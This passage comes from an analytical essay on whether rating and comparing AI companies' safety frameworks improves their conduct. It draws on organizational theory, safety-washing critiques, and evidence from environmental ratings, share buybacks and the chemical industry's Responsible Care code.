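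The form of the comparison probably matters too. METR's table, which gives no marks, is like the message without a face, while the Future of Life Institute's letter grades add approval or disapproval. SaferAI's low percentages would also discourage the leading company from relaxing, because they show that even it has much to improve. In his lecture, Powell asks when organizations "look up" and when they "look across". A list of the best provisions gives companies something to look up to, whereas an average encourages them to look across at their peers.

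Competitor-relative clauses, which tie a company's safeguards to those of its competitors, encourage companies to compare themselves with competitors whose safeguards are weaker. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen companies with frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The rationale for these clauses is that once a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, the danger already exists, so another weakly protected model adds little.

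This reasoning often fails because a second company taking the same risk adds to the total. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model roughly doubles the risk. Harmful health advice likewise reaches more people when more companies give it. OpenAI's version of the clause offers some protection, because the company promises to remain more protective than the rival and to announce the change. But if the rival is very careless, OpenAI could reduce its own protections a lot and still remain slightly more protective.

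### The theory applied to AI organizations

Johnson applies DiMaggio and Powell's work to what he calls the responsible AI field, where organizations publish principles, appoint advisory boards and hire responsible-AI leads. He thinks these steps mainly signal that an organization belongs among those that take AI seriously, and that whether they change decisions is often secondary. This is his anecdotal impression, and most of the organizations he has in mind use AI but don't build the most capable models.

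Research on other AI organizations gives the theory partial support. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (2024) found that financial firms had come to oversee AI models in similar ways, partly because of regulation, though the details varied by firm. It concluded that isomorphism explained only part of this convergence. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that institutional pressures strongly influenced AI startups, but that some founders complied while others avoided or resisted the pressure. Practices were better adopted where regulators and the profession wanted the same thing.

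The frontier companies may fit the same pattern. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having similar "bones", though their thresholds still differ considerably.

The theory is also weak at explaining why some organizations stay different. Beckert argues that each of its mechanisms can make organizations less alike as well as more alike. A powerful organization may have no interest in making others resemble it, and existing arrangements tend to last because they give power to people who benefit from them. Powell accepts some of this criticism. He says that if he were reviewing the 1983 article today, he would object, among other things, that it doesn't explain what happens when the three pressures conflict. An AI company could easily face such a conflict, with its researchers asking for a stricter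 safeguard and its customers for a looser one.

### The case for a common minimum

Companies can become both more alike and better when some of them start from nothing. Suppose five companies' frameworks score 0, 0, 15, 25 and 34. If the first two rise to 15 and the others stay the same, the average rises from 14.8 to 20.8 and the gap between the highest and lowest scores falls from 34 to 19. A minimum affects only the companies below it, but companies above an average may also move down toward it.

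In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum of this kind. Companies would share a lowest acceptable threshold and a procedure for measuring it, and any company could set a stricter threshold. They argue that this would reduce the pressure to match a competitor's weaker rules, because outsiders could see which companies fell short.

For the misuse of AI in cyberattacks or biological weapons, they would measure the threshold by expected harm:

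expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI model raised attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm would be $45 million, so the model would add $25 million. A common minimum would set how much added harm requires stronger safeguards. Companies could still choose different safeguards, which would preserve some of the variety that Johnson wants to protect.

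The numbers needed to set a minimum are hard to obtain. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for cyberattacks as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a minimum for biological weapons. Nobody yet has the power to enforce a minimum.

A minimum drawn from what companies already promise will also tend to be low. Anterola and colleagues judged that OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks was close enough to Google DeepMind's for the two to share a minimum. They saw no way to do the same for OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, because neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had an equivalent. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold.

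## The view that companies copy the wording and leave practice unchanged

A shared minimum protects people only if companies do what they have written down. Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that many organizations don't, and that this can help them survive. They distinguished an organization's formal structure (its official departments, positions, programs and policies) from its daily work. They proposed that organizations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect any responsible organization to have them, whereas most theorists thought the purpose was to coordinate the work.

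An employer that puts up "No Smoking" signs protects itself against a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces the rule. A company may also hire economists whose analyses nobody reads. The analyses still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. A frontier safety framework could protect an AI company in the same way after an accident.

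When the rule gets in the way of the work, an organization could refuse to adopt it, but would lose the legitimacy that adoption brings. It could admit that the rule doesn't fit its work, but that would discredit the rule. It could promise reform, but it would be conceding that its present arrangements are inadequate. Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations usually find it easier to keep the rule on paper, let employees work as circumstances require, and avoid checking whether the work follows the rule.

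### When to expect a gap

Meyer and Rowan expected this decoupling where a rule conflicts with efficiency, where goals are vague and where inspection is weak. They wrote that hospitals promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Car makers have less freedom, because customers and governments can inspect every car. Accrediting agencies and government bodies also tend to accept an organization's credentials at face value, because an inspection implies distrust and may reveal something embarrassing.

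AI companies meet all three conditions to some degree. Safeguards cost money and can delay a release, nobody can easily measure how well they prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, and graders depend on what the companies disclose. But outsiders can inspect some safeguards more easily than others. Anyone can try to jailbreak a released model, while almost nobody outside a company can check how it protects its model weights or tests a model it hasn't released. The gap between wording and practice should therefore be wider for security and internal testing than for the filters on public products.

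Meyer and Rowan also expected organizations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but quite different practices. If they were right, the growing similarity of AI companies' frameworks is weak evidence that the companies behave alike. Their argument was theoretical, though, and developed from research on schools.

### Policies that nobody carries out and policies that don't work

Powell, who co-wrote the 1983 article on isomorphism, later helped revise the idea of decoupling. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that researchers had concentrated on policy–practice decoupling, in which organizations don't carry out their policies. They thought that means–ends decoupling, in which an organization carries out a policy that does little to achieve its purpose, had become more common and mattered more.

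Suppose a framework requires a company to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Policy–practice decoupling occurs if the company is behind schedule and releases a model without running the test. Means–ends decoupling occurs if the company always runs the test, but the test consists of multiple-choice questions that provide little evidence of whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

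Either gap can leave a company equally unprotected:

chance of catching a dangerous model = chance that the company runs the test × chance that the test reveals the danger

| Invented company | Chance that it runs the test | Chance that the test reveals the danger | Chance of catching the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, often skipped | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Weak test, always run | 100% | 40% | 40% |

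An auditor who checks only whether the tests took place would find fault with the first company and pass the second. The gap between text and practice, *T* − *P*, has the same limitation. Text and practice are scored on the same criteria, so a company that promises a useless test and runs it has a gap of zero. Stricter auditing could make matters worse. If auditors insist on tests they can easily verify, companies have a reason to choose a simple standard test over weeks of open-ended probing by experts, which might reveal more.

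Bromley and Powell also describe how organizations that try to monitor activities with unclear results develop more complex internal structures, constantly reform themselves, and often divert resources from their main goals. An AI company in this position might keep expanding its safety department and revise its framework every year without making its models any safer.

Neither kind of gap has to be deliberate. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some nonprofits lacked the skills to put such a plan into practice, while others made planning a routine but struggled to fit it to their existing priorities. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinationals and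 found that companies under identical pressures departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without central coordination, some gaps were intentional and others emerged unintentionally. Similarly, an AI company might not run a promised test because its testing team ran out of time or because management never meant to pay for it.

### Share buybacks that companies announced and didn't complete

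Researchers can rarely measure the gap between policy and practice across many companies. Share buybacks are an exception, because a plan authorizes a company to buy a set number of its own shares, and researchers can compare that number with how many it bought. In the 1980s investors welcomed buybacks as a way to return cash that managers might otherwise spend on acquisitions or perks, and share prices usually rose when a company announced one. But the plans set no dates for the purchases, so a company could announce a plan and then buy few shares or none.

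In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), Westphal and Zajac studied 412 large and medium-sized American companies. These companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In each of the five years after adopting a plan, companies bought an average of 9% of the shares they could still have bought under it. Under their earlier plans, they had left an average of 57% of the authorized shares unbought. Westphal and Zajac had earlier found a wider gap between policy and practice in long-term incentive plans, which companies presented as a way to tie the chief executive's pay to shareholders' interests. Companies never granted any shares under 54% of those plans.

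Chief executives lose control over cash when their company buys back shares, so Westphal and Zajac expected a wider gap where the chief executive dominated the board. They measured this power by:

- the chief executive's tenure compared with that of the directors
- the proportion of directors appointed after the chief executive
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much stock the directors owned

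Companies bought back less stock if they had more powerful chief executives, shared directors with companies that had not fulfilled their own buyback plans, or had previously adopted an incentive plan without fully using it. The last two effects were stronger where the chief executive was powerful. Companies can apparently learn from their peers and their own past how to get credit for a promise without keeping it.

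The effects were modest. Companies whose chief executive's power was one standard deviation above average bought about 0.4 percentage points less a year, against an average of 9%. Companies whose peers bought nothing bought about 2 points less than those whose peers completed their plans. The researchers allowed for cash flow, debt and other financial differences, but a lawsuit or a price war could still have stopped a company from buying. Failing to complete a buyback doesn't prove deceit. Baker, Veit and Powell, in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, point out that deliberately announcing a larger buyback than the company expects to make is illegal, although the likely rise in the share price gives companies an incentive to do it.

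Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, examined more than 400 corporations over ten years. Their results suggest that a company's share price rose when it adopted an incentive plan, even if it never used the plan, and that adoption made other reforms to curb the chief executive's power less likely. An unkept promise can therefore be worse than no promise, because it reduces the pressure for more effective reforms.

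The gap may also grow as a practice spreads. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that early adopters of these plans were more likely to use them as intended, while later adopters may have wanted mainly to look respectable. If AI companies follow a similar pattern, the gap would be wider at those that published a framework only after the Seoul summit.

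### The charge of safety-washing

Critics of AI companies call safety measures adopted for show "safety-washing", a term modelled on greenwashing. *Beware safety washing*, a LessWrong post, defines it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this isn't so. The post compares it to misleading food labels, which also harm the few farmers who have worked to treat their animals better. An AI company that pays for real safeguards would suffer in the same way if customers couldn't tell it from one that only describes them.

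Some critics object to the respectability that companies gain. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) attacked the British summit at which Amodei had called for a race to the top, complaining that the prime minister had interviewed Elon Musk about AI safety despite Musk's "abysmal" safety record at Tesla and Twitter. The complaint about the choice of guest is fair, but it isn't evidence about any company's safety framework.

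In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make a more substantial criticism, arguing that companies also use evaluation frameworks and AI alignment techniques to influence the law and hold off regulation. A technique could work as the company says and still have this effect. The finding that unused incentive plans discouraged further reform makes their argument more plausible, though investors are easier to satisfy than some legislators.

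Other critics expect companies to abandon their promises openly. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard these policies "once they become inconvenient", as quoted in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Two years later, the reviewers for the AI Safety Index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

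These retreats support the prediction, but they are also some evidence against the view that the wording never mattered. A company that can ignore a promise without consequence has little reason to embarrass itself by deleting it. The deletions suggest that the promises had started to constrain the companies, or that the companies feared they would. Deleting a promise also narrows the gap between text and practice by weakening the text.

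*Safety Washing*, a paper on language models, uses the term differently, to mean the tendency of current evaluations to overestimate how safe a model is. This can happen without anyone intending to mislead. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer raise a related doubt about the frameworks. They argue that bridge builders can reasonably estimate how bad a collapse would be, while AI developers talk about outcomes as extreme as human extinction and disagree heavily about them. On this view, a company could follow its framework fully and still have no good grounds for confidence.

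Both are criticisms of means–ends decoupling. "Washing" is a misleading name for it because the word implies dishonesty, which critics can't show without evidence of what a company's managers intended. They can show that a test is weak just by finding a dangerous model that would pass it.

### When words adopted for show become binding

Meyer and Rowan themselves didn't think ceremony was always empty. They wrote that employees who publicly support a formal structure also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". Later researchers have asked whether such commitments can eventually bring practice into line with the formal structure.

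*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) uses interviews and public documents to trace how people talked over time about the Equator Principles, a voluntary social and environmental standard for banks that finance large projects. Some people presented the standard's rapid spread as a success, while others questioned whether it affected what banks did. Both accounts eventually gave way to one of gradual commitment. In responding to criticism from campaigners, the banks indirectly admitted that their practice lagged behind their words and "talked" themselves into corrective measures. Haack and colleagues conclude that this gap between words and practice, known as decoupling, may be only temporary.

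They call this evidence tentative, and it mainly concerns what people said. It doesn't establish that the banks turned down harmful projects more often. A story about gradual commitment also resembles the promise of reform that Meyer and Rowan described, which an organization can repeat for years.

In the buyback research, by contrast, companies that had left one promise unfulfilled were more likely to leave another unfulfilled. The results probably differ because campaigners scrutinized the banks, whereas Westphal and Zajac saw little reason for investors to monitor whether companies completed their buybacks.

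Employees can also hold a company to its word, as Karnofsky believes they did with Anthropic's filters. Anthropic's leadership supported that goal, which probably helped. In the buyback study, companies with more powerful chief executives, who stood to lose control over cash, bought back slightly less of the stock they had announced they would buy.

Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly build frameworks into reporting requirements. This is beginning to give courts and regulators a legal basis for holding a company to its framework. But compulsion can also produce compliance only on paper. Bromley and colleagues cite a study of the worldwide spread of stock exchanges, which found that decoupling of policy from practice was more likely where coercion had driven adoption. A law that requires companies to publish a framework, without checking what they do, could have the same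 result.

Journalists and campaigners are most effective when they can see the harm. Haack and colleagues cite clear-cut forests and oil spills as damage that leads the public to demand inspection. A missing safeguard against biological weapons is not visible in this way. Outsiders can enforce a promise to publish a test report on the day a model is released much more easily than a promise to protect its weights from theft, because they can see at once whether the report is there.

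## Do rated companies improve? Evidence from environmental and social ratings

Outsiders can check pollution more easily than they can check how an AI company protects its model weights. American law requires plants in many industries to report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they release each year, so researchers can see whether a company with a poor rating went on to pollute less. Several studies use the ratings of KLD Research & Analytics, an agency that assessed companies for socially minded investors. KLD checked each company for seven environmental strengths, such as recycling or clean energy, and seven concerns, such as hazardous waste or trouble with regulators.

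### What happened when a rating agency widened its coverage

Raters usually choose which companies to rate, and the companies they choose may differ from the rest in ways that also affect pollution. KLD's expansion in the early 2000s largely avoids this problem, because KLD selected companies by size and the companies had no say. The agency had previously rated the companies in two stock indices. It extended its ratings to the thousand largest listed American companies in 2001, and to the next two thousand in 2003.

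In *How firms respond to being rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel expected companies with poor ratings to react most strongly, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain by improving. An earlier version of their study, *Shamed and Able* (2007), covers 653 small and medium-sized listed companies from 1999 to 2004. A company counted as poorly rated if KLD's first assessment listed at least one concern and no strengths. The researchers measured how each newly rated company's emissions changed after its first rating, then subtracted the change at companies that KLD never rated in those years. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the companies equally, such as a new technology.

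Emissions at the poorly rated companies ended up about 47% lower than if they had followed the trend at unrated companies. They also fell further than emissions at companies with better ratings. The poorly rated companies' penalties for breaking environmental rules fell by about 43% relative to the unrated companies. Regulators impose these penalties, so the drop helps confirm the emissions figures, which companies report themselves.

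Nearly all of the improvement came from poorly rated companies that had released more pollution per dollar of revenue than was typical for their industry. Their emissions fell by about 52% relative to similarly dirty companies without a rating. Among the cleaner companies, Chatterji and Toffel detected no difference between those with poor ratings, better ratings or none.

They explain this by cost, since a dirty plant still has cheap improvements to make, while a clean one may need expensive new equipment. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) list some cheap improvements in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*. A maker of electrical equipment released less copper after reducing its margin of error in cutting wire from 10% to 7%, and a chemicals firm had supervisors look for leaks every four hours. Changes like these can even save money.

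A poor rating can also give a company a financial reason to respond. When KLD downgraded Coca-Cola in 2006 over its labor and environmental practices in developing countries, the pension provider TIAA-CREF sold more than $50 million of the company's stock.

Some of the poorly rated companies might have improved anyway. "Substantial emissions" was one of KLD's concerns, so an unusually bad year could have given a company a poor rating just before its emissions returned to normal. Chatterji and Toffel checked that emissions relative to sales had been moving in parallel before the ratings began, but they could compare only 1999 with 2000. They also acknowledge that the companies may have been responding to other political or economic pressures.

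### The effect of having rated peers

KLD's expansion also changed how many of a company's competitors had ratings. Sharkey and Bromley asked whether this made a difference beyond the effect of the company's own rating. They used 854 yearly observations of 252 companies between 2000 and 2004. They counted companies as peers if the product descriptions that listed companies must file each year had similar wording.

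Their statistical model has a separate constant for each company, known as a firm fixed effect. In simplified form:

ln(emissions + 1) = company's constant + *a* × own rating + *b* × percentage of peers rated + other factors

The constant accounts for whatever stays the same about a company, such as its location or culture, so the estimate depends only on how each company changes from year to year. The other factors include the company's size, its number of plants and a steady trend over time. The estimate of *b* was −0.068, which means that each additional percentage point in the share of peers that were rated was associated with about 6.6% lower emissions (e^(−0.068) ≈ 0.934).

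That figure is too large to take literally. A ten-point rise in the share of rated peers would go with a fall of about half in emissions, and KLD's expansion raised that share by far more than ten points. The estimate may be so large partly because of how Sharkey and Bromley took logarithms. They added 1 to every company's emissions because zero has no logarithm. The logarithm then falls by 6.9 for a company that goes from 1,000 pounds to none, but by only 0.7 for one that halves its emissions from ten million pounds. A few small polluters that stop reporting any emissions could therefore change the estimate a lot while changing total emissions very little. Chatterji and Toffel used the same transformation, so their percentages need the same caution, and in both studies the direction of the results is more reliable than the size.

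The average also conceals big differences between companies. Unrated companies as a whole did not respond to rated peers. The table converts the estimates for different settings into percentages, showing the change in emissions that went with one more percentage point of rated peers:

| Company's own rating | Less competitive industry | More competitive industry | Less regulated industry | More regulated industry |
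|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No clear change | −32% | No clear change | −26% |
| Good, mixed or neutral | −7% | −11% | −9% | −11% |
| None | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | −7% |

Poorly rated companies responded to rated peers only where competition or regulation was strong. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that a rating influences companies when somebody might act on it. In a competitive industry, customers who dislike a company's rating can easily switch to a competitor, and they have more alternatives when competitors are better rated. In a regulated industry, even an unrated company may clean up because it expects a rating soon or learns from rated peers. In *One way to tame polluters* (Chicago Booth Review, 2015), Sharkey called the expansion "a shock to these firms".

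The estimates for poorly rated companies are the least certain. These companies made up only about 8% of the observations, or roughly 70, and the table splits them into smaller groups. A fall of 32% for each point would eliminate almost all of a company's emissions after ten points. In competitive industries, poorly rated companies with an average share of rated peers increased their emissions relative to unrated companies. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that some may have chosen to focus on the market rather than the environment. The regulated industries in the study also include mining, chemicals, paper and oil refining, which pollute heavily and so have more to cut.

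These results also cast some doubt on the idea that companies improve mainly out of shame, since being rated at all seems to have mattered about as much in this sample as being rated poorly. Companies with good, mixed or neutral ratings cut their emissions relative to unrated companies too, and their cuts were not statistically distinguishable from those of poorly rated companies.

Companies might have reported lower emissions without reducing them. To test this, Sharkey and Bromley compared companies headquartered in states that inspect many regulated plants with companies headquartered in states that inspect few. A false report is riskier where inspections are common, so if companies were inventing their reductions, the reported fall should have been smaller there, but it wasn't. The test is fairly weak, because the inspection data come from 2009, several years after the emissions data,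 and a company's plants may not be in the same state as its headquarters. But the ratings also gave little sign of manipulation. The proportion of rated companies with good ratings fell from 11.5% in 2001 to 4.7% in 2004, while reported emissions fell.

Even if the reductions were real, rated peers may not have caused them, since neither ratings nor peers were assigned at random. The share of rated peers rose for most companies at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else that changed between 2000 and 2004. When Sharkey and Bromley added rated peers to their model, the estimated yearly decline in log emissions dropped from 0.86 to 0.51, because part of the decline they had attributed to the passage of time was now attributed to rated peers. They could not adjust for each year separately because the years of KLD's expansion overlapped too closely with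 the ratings. They did control for the size of a company's peers and for whether those peers' emissions were falling, and the association remained.

### What happened when facilities could see each other's emissions

Publishing comparable figures may change behavior even if nobody turns them into grades. Since 2010 a federal program has required thousands of large industrial facilities to report their greenhouse gas emissions, often for each boiler or furnace. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released the first figures in January 2012. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, used the two-year delay between measurement and publication to separate their effects.

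Tomar compared American facilities with Canadian ones, which had been disclosing their emissions for years. After the American figures came out, American facilities' emissions fell by 7.9% relative to those of Canadian facilities in the same industries. The facilities don't seem to have cut emissions by moving production abroad, since the reductions were concentrated in industries such as cement, whose products are too heavy to ship far. They also didn't simply produce less, because emissions per unit of output fell by about 7%. This last estimate is less reliable, because Tomar had to infer output from other pollutants and the result stops being statistically significant when the model includes every control.

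Facilities' emissions also became more alike. Within an industry, the standard deviation of emissions fell by 20%, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles fell by 31%. If every facility had cut its emissions by 7.9%, both measures would have fallen by only 7.9%, so the biggest emitters probably made larger percentage cuts than the rest.

Tomar's best evidence that large emitters were not just catching up as better technology spread comes from the timing of publication. During 2012, managers could look up competitors' emissions for 2010 but not yet for 2011. Facilities that looked dirty next to their local competitors on the 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012. Comparing them on the 2011 figures did not help predict the cuts any further. If the facilities had just been catching up, the more recent figures should have predicted the cuts better.

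Other signs that managers used the figures are weaker. Facilities made larger cuts if their owners regularly looked up other companies' financial filings, but this result is clear only in a dataset that correctly identifies the searching company about 60% of the time. Facilities also shifted slightly toward the industrial processes of cleaner competitors (6.3%) and away from those of dirtier ones (3.4%), but Tomar had no Canadian data on processes for comparison.

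Comparison showed the facilities where they could improve, but they still needed a reason to do it. Tomar thinks that reason was partly the fear of new laws. Emissions fell by about five percentage points more at facilities in states whose senators voted for climate legislation. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public, and the reductions were larger at facilities whose owners weren't listed on a stock exchange. In Yang, Muller and Liang's study of an emissions reporting program, however, listed companies cut their plants' emissions more, which fits with pressure from shareholders.

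Emissions didn't change significantly when facilities began measuring them and reporting them only to the EPA. But Tomar had to estimate emissions for the years before the program, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

The program's future became uncertain in September 2025, when the EPA proposed reconsidering it. If publication stops, researchers could test whether emissions rise again once facilities can no longer see how they compare with one another.

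### What happens above the average

Laggards can catch up without any company improving on the field's best practice. Standards ratchet up only if some companies keep improving after they have passed the average.

South Korean companies seem to have responded mainly to below-average ratings. The Korean Economic Justice Institute, the research arm of a civic group, lists the 200 companies it considers most socially responsible each year. An analysis of 278 companies between 2011 and 2015 found that the further a company's rating was below its industry's average, the higher its rating tended to be a year later. Ratings above the average didn't produce a similar improvement. Neither did below-average ratings among companies with famous brands, perhaps because their reputations were already secure.

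This is weaker evidence than the studies of pollution, because the outcome measured was the rating itself. Companies that dropped off the list received a score of zero for that year, so their scores could only go up afterward. Some of the apparent effort to catch up could therefore be companies moving on and off the list in the ordinary way.

In the early 1990s, being rated as generous seems to have made some American companies give less to charity. The ratings firm KLD gave this rating to companies that donated at least 1.5% of their pretax profits, and hoped that the others would donate more. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that the others didn't, and that the companies rated as generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from over 2% of profits to about 1.5%. These companies had given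 more than the others for many years before the ratings began, so they were probably not just returning to normal after an unusually generous year.

Lewis and Carlos offer two explanations. Investors at the time expected managers to maximize shareholder returns, and a company's being labeled generous showed them that some of the money was going elsewhere. Managers may also have feared the scrutiny that comes with a reputation for virtue. Financial analysts and institutional investors eventually penalized companies with favorable ratings, but more slowly than the companies cut their giving, which suggests that managers had anticipated the penalty.

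A simpler possible explanation is that companies cut their giving to the minimum needed to keep the label. Average giving fell to almost exactly the 1.5% that KLD required, which is where a company would stop if it wanted to keep the label as cheaply as possible. A company that wanted to lose the label would have had to go lower. We can't tell from an average which the companies were doing. In either case, a pass mark gave them no reason to exceed it, and it gave companies far below it little reward for small improvements.

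Other work by Carlos and Lewis supports the idea that managers fear scrutiny. In *Green hush*, they studied 18 years of data on companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which recognizes the top 10% in each industry. Companies became less likely to publicize their place in the index when they faced boycotts or protests.

*Board reform versus profits*, an article on ratings of corporate governance, argues that companies give public ratings a lower priority than their established profit goals. Carlos is more hopeful about the long run, saying in Allen's *BYU Marriott Study Shows When Good Corporate Ratings Are a Bad Thing* that ratings can start a conversation that changes what society values, so that companies might respond quite differently a couple of decades later.

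### Applying the findings to AI companies

Of the three views, this research most supports the one that comparison makes companies improve, but mainly for companies that are behind. The dirtiest facilities cut pollution the most, partly because they could still make cheap improvements. Some AI companies are in a similar position. A company with no framework can borrow one that a competitor has published, and a company that doesn't publish test results can start doing so at little cost. But more expensive safeguards, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, don't pay for themselves the way repairing a leak does.

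The results on competition are harder to apply to AI because Sharkey and Bromley measured competition by how widely sales were spread among the companies in an industry. By this measure, a market with three to five leading AI developers would probably count as uncompetitive, however fiercely they compete. The results on regulation are easier to apply, since California and the European Union now have laws about safety frameworks. If AI companies behave like the chemical and paper companies, poor grades should have more effect now than they did in 2023, and ungraded companies may also respond.

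The American facilities reduced their greenhouse gas emissions only after the figures became public, which is relevant to how much AI companies should publish. A law requiring AI companies to send their safety test results to a regulator in confidence might help the regulator, but it wouldn't let companies see where their competitors do better. The emissions figures were also detailed enough for a manager to see what to fix. A letter grade for a whole company doesn't provide that detail. METR's side-by-side passages and SaferAI's scores on individual criteria come closer, though they mostly describe what companies have written. Some of the most useful details would also be dangerous to publish. Unlike a cement company describing its furnaces, an AI company that describes exactly how it protects its model weights may help someone steal them.

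Tomar's results weaken the bleakest form of the second view, because they show that companies can become more alike and better at the same time. The average improved as the spread shrank, as it would if lagging companies caught up with the leader. But the average and spread don't show whether the cleanest facilities improved, and these could have stood still or even become slightly dirtier while the others caught up.

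The generosity study is more troubling for the leading companies. In the experiment on household electricity, a happy face kept thrifty households from using more, whereas KLD's approval seems to have led generous companies to give less. This may be because using less electricity saves a household money, while charity, like most AI safeguards, costs a company money. An AI company with the best safety grade might worry that customers will expect its models to refuse too many requests, or that investors will think it too cautious. Whether a top grade encourages a company or makes it uneasy probably depends on how much its customers, staff and investors value safety.

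Graders can reduce this risk by using a scale that keeps rewarding improvement, like SaferAI's percentages, which gives a leading company more reason to keep improving than a pass mark does. A table like METR's, which records only whether a framework contains an element, works more like a pass mark, such as KLD's line at 1.5%.

The view that only the wording changes is weakest on emissions, because a company can't reduce the pounds of chemicals it releases by rewriting a policy. It could falsify its reports, but the fall in penalties and the comparison of inspection rates both suggest that this was not the main explanation. The view is more plausible where ratings reward good practices. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) found that companies with more of KLD's environmental concerns polluted slightly more in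 later years, but that KLD's list of strengths did not accurately predict pollution. Raters also often disagree about the same company, as *Do ratings of firms converge?* found for six established raters.

Companies earn most of their marks in SaferAI's ratings by describing good practices, so these marks resemble KLD's "strengths". Documented failures, such as releasing a model without a promised test report, resemble KLD's "concerns". The record of pollution suggests that graders should give these failures considerable weight, though they would have to avoid punishing the companies that disclose the most about their own mistakes.

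Much of what matters in AI safety doesn't produce a yearly figure like pounds of chemicals. If a plant that releases 100,000 pounds a year cuts this by a tenth, its next report will show the difference. But suppose an AI company's new safeguard halves the chance of a catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe rises from about 95% to 97.5%. Five such years would be likely with or without the safeguard, so they would be almost no evidence of whether it worked.

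Some parts of AI safety are easier to measure than others. Outsiders can track how often a fixed set of jailbreaks succeeds against each company's models, or how many days after releasing a model a company publishes its test results. If comparison affects AI companies as it affected polluters, the improvement should be easiest to see in these figures. But a better jailbreak score could overstate the gain in safety, because a company can train its models to resist the particular jailbreaks in the test.

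Even with good figures, researchers would struggle to show that ratings caused AI companies to improve. KLD's expansion let Chatterji and Toffel study hundreds of companies and compare rated ones with a large unrated group. But there are only a few leading AI developers, and raters choose them because they are prominent. Unrated companies are likely to be smaller, less capable or less exposed to public pressure, so they would be a poor guide to how the leaders would have behaved without ratings.

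## Do better scores mean better conduct? Evidence from other industries

Most scores depend more on what a company writes, which procedures it sets up and which figures it publishes than on measured results such as pounds of emissions. A company can improve its documents, procedures and disclosures without becoming safer. American chemical companies are a useful test case because many adopted a common code of good practice while the law required them to report their emissions.

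### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favorable opinion of the chemical industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Polls showed that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with a program called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

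King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the program. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another.

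King and Lenox used government data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant with others of its kind:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size making that type of product

The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals. (The researchers measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognized its name or brands.) Members also tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry, and to pollute more than expected even for those parts. This makes sense if companies joined for protection, since a dirty company has more to fear from campaigners and lawsuits.

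Members' relative emissions then improved more slowly than those of non-members. The difference was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in companies' yearly changes. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox added a separate constant for each company, but that version of the model can estimate the difference only from the few companies that joined late or left early.

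Total emissions show a similar pattern. After 1990, non-members' yearly cuts grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more, by drawing campaigners' attention to them. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions while falling behind non-members.

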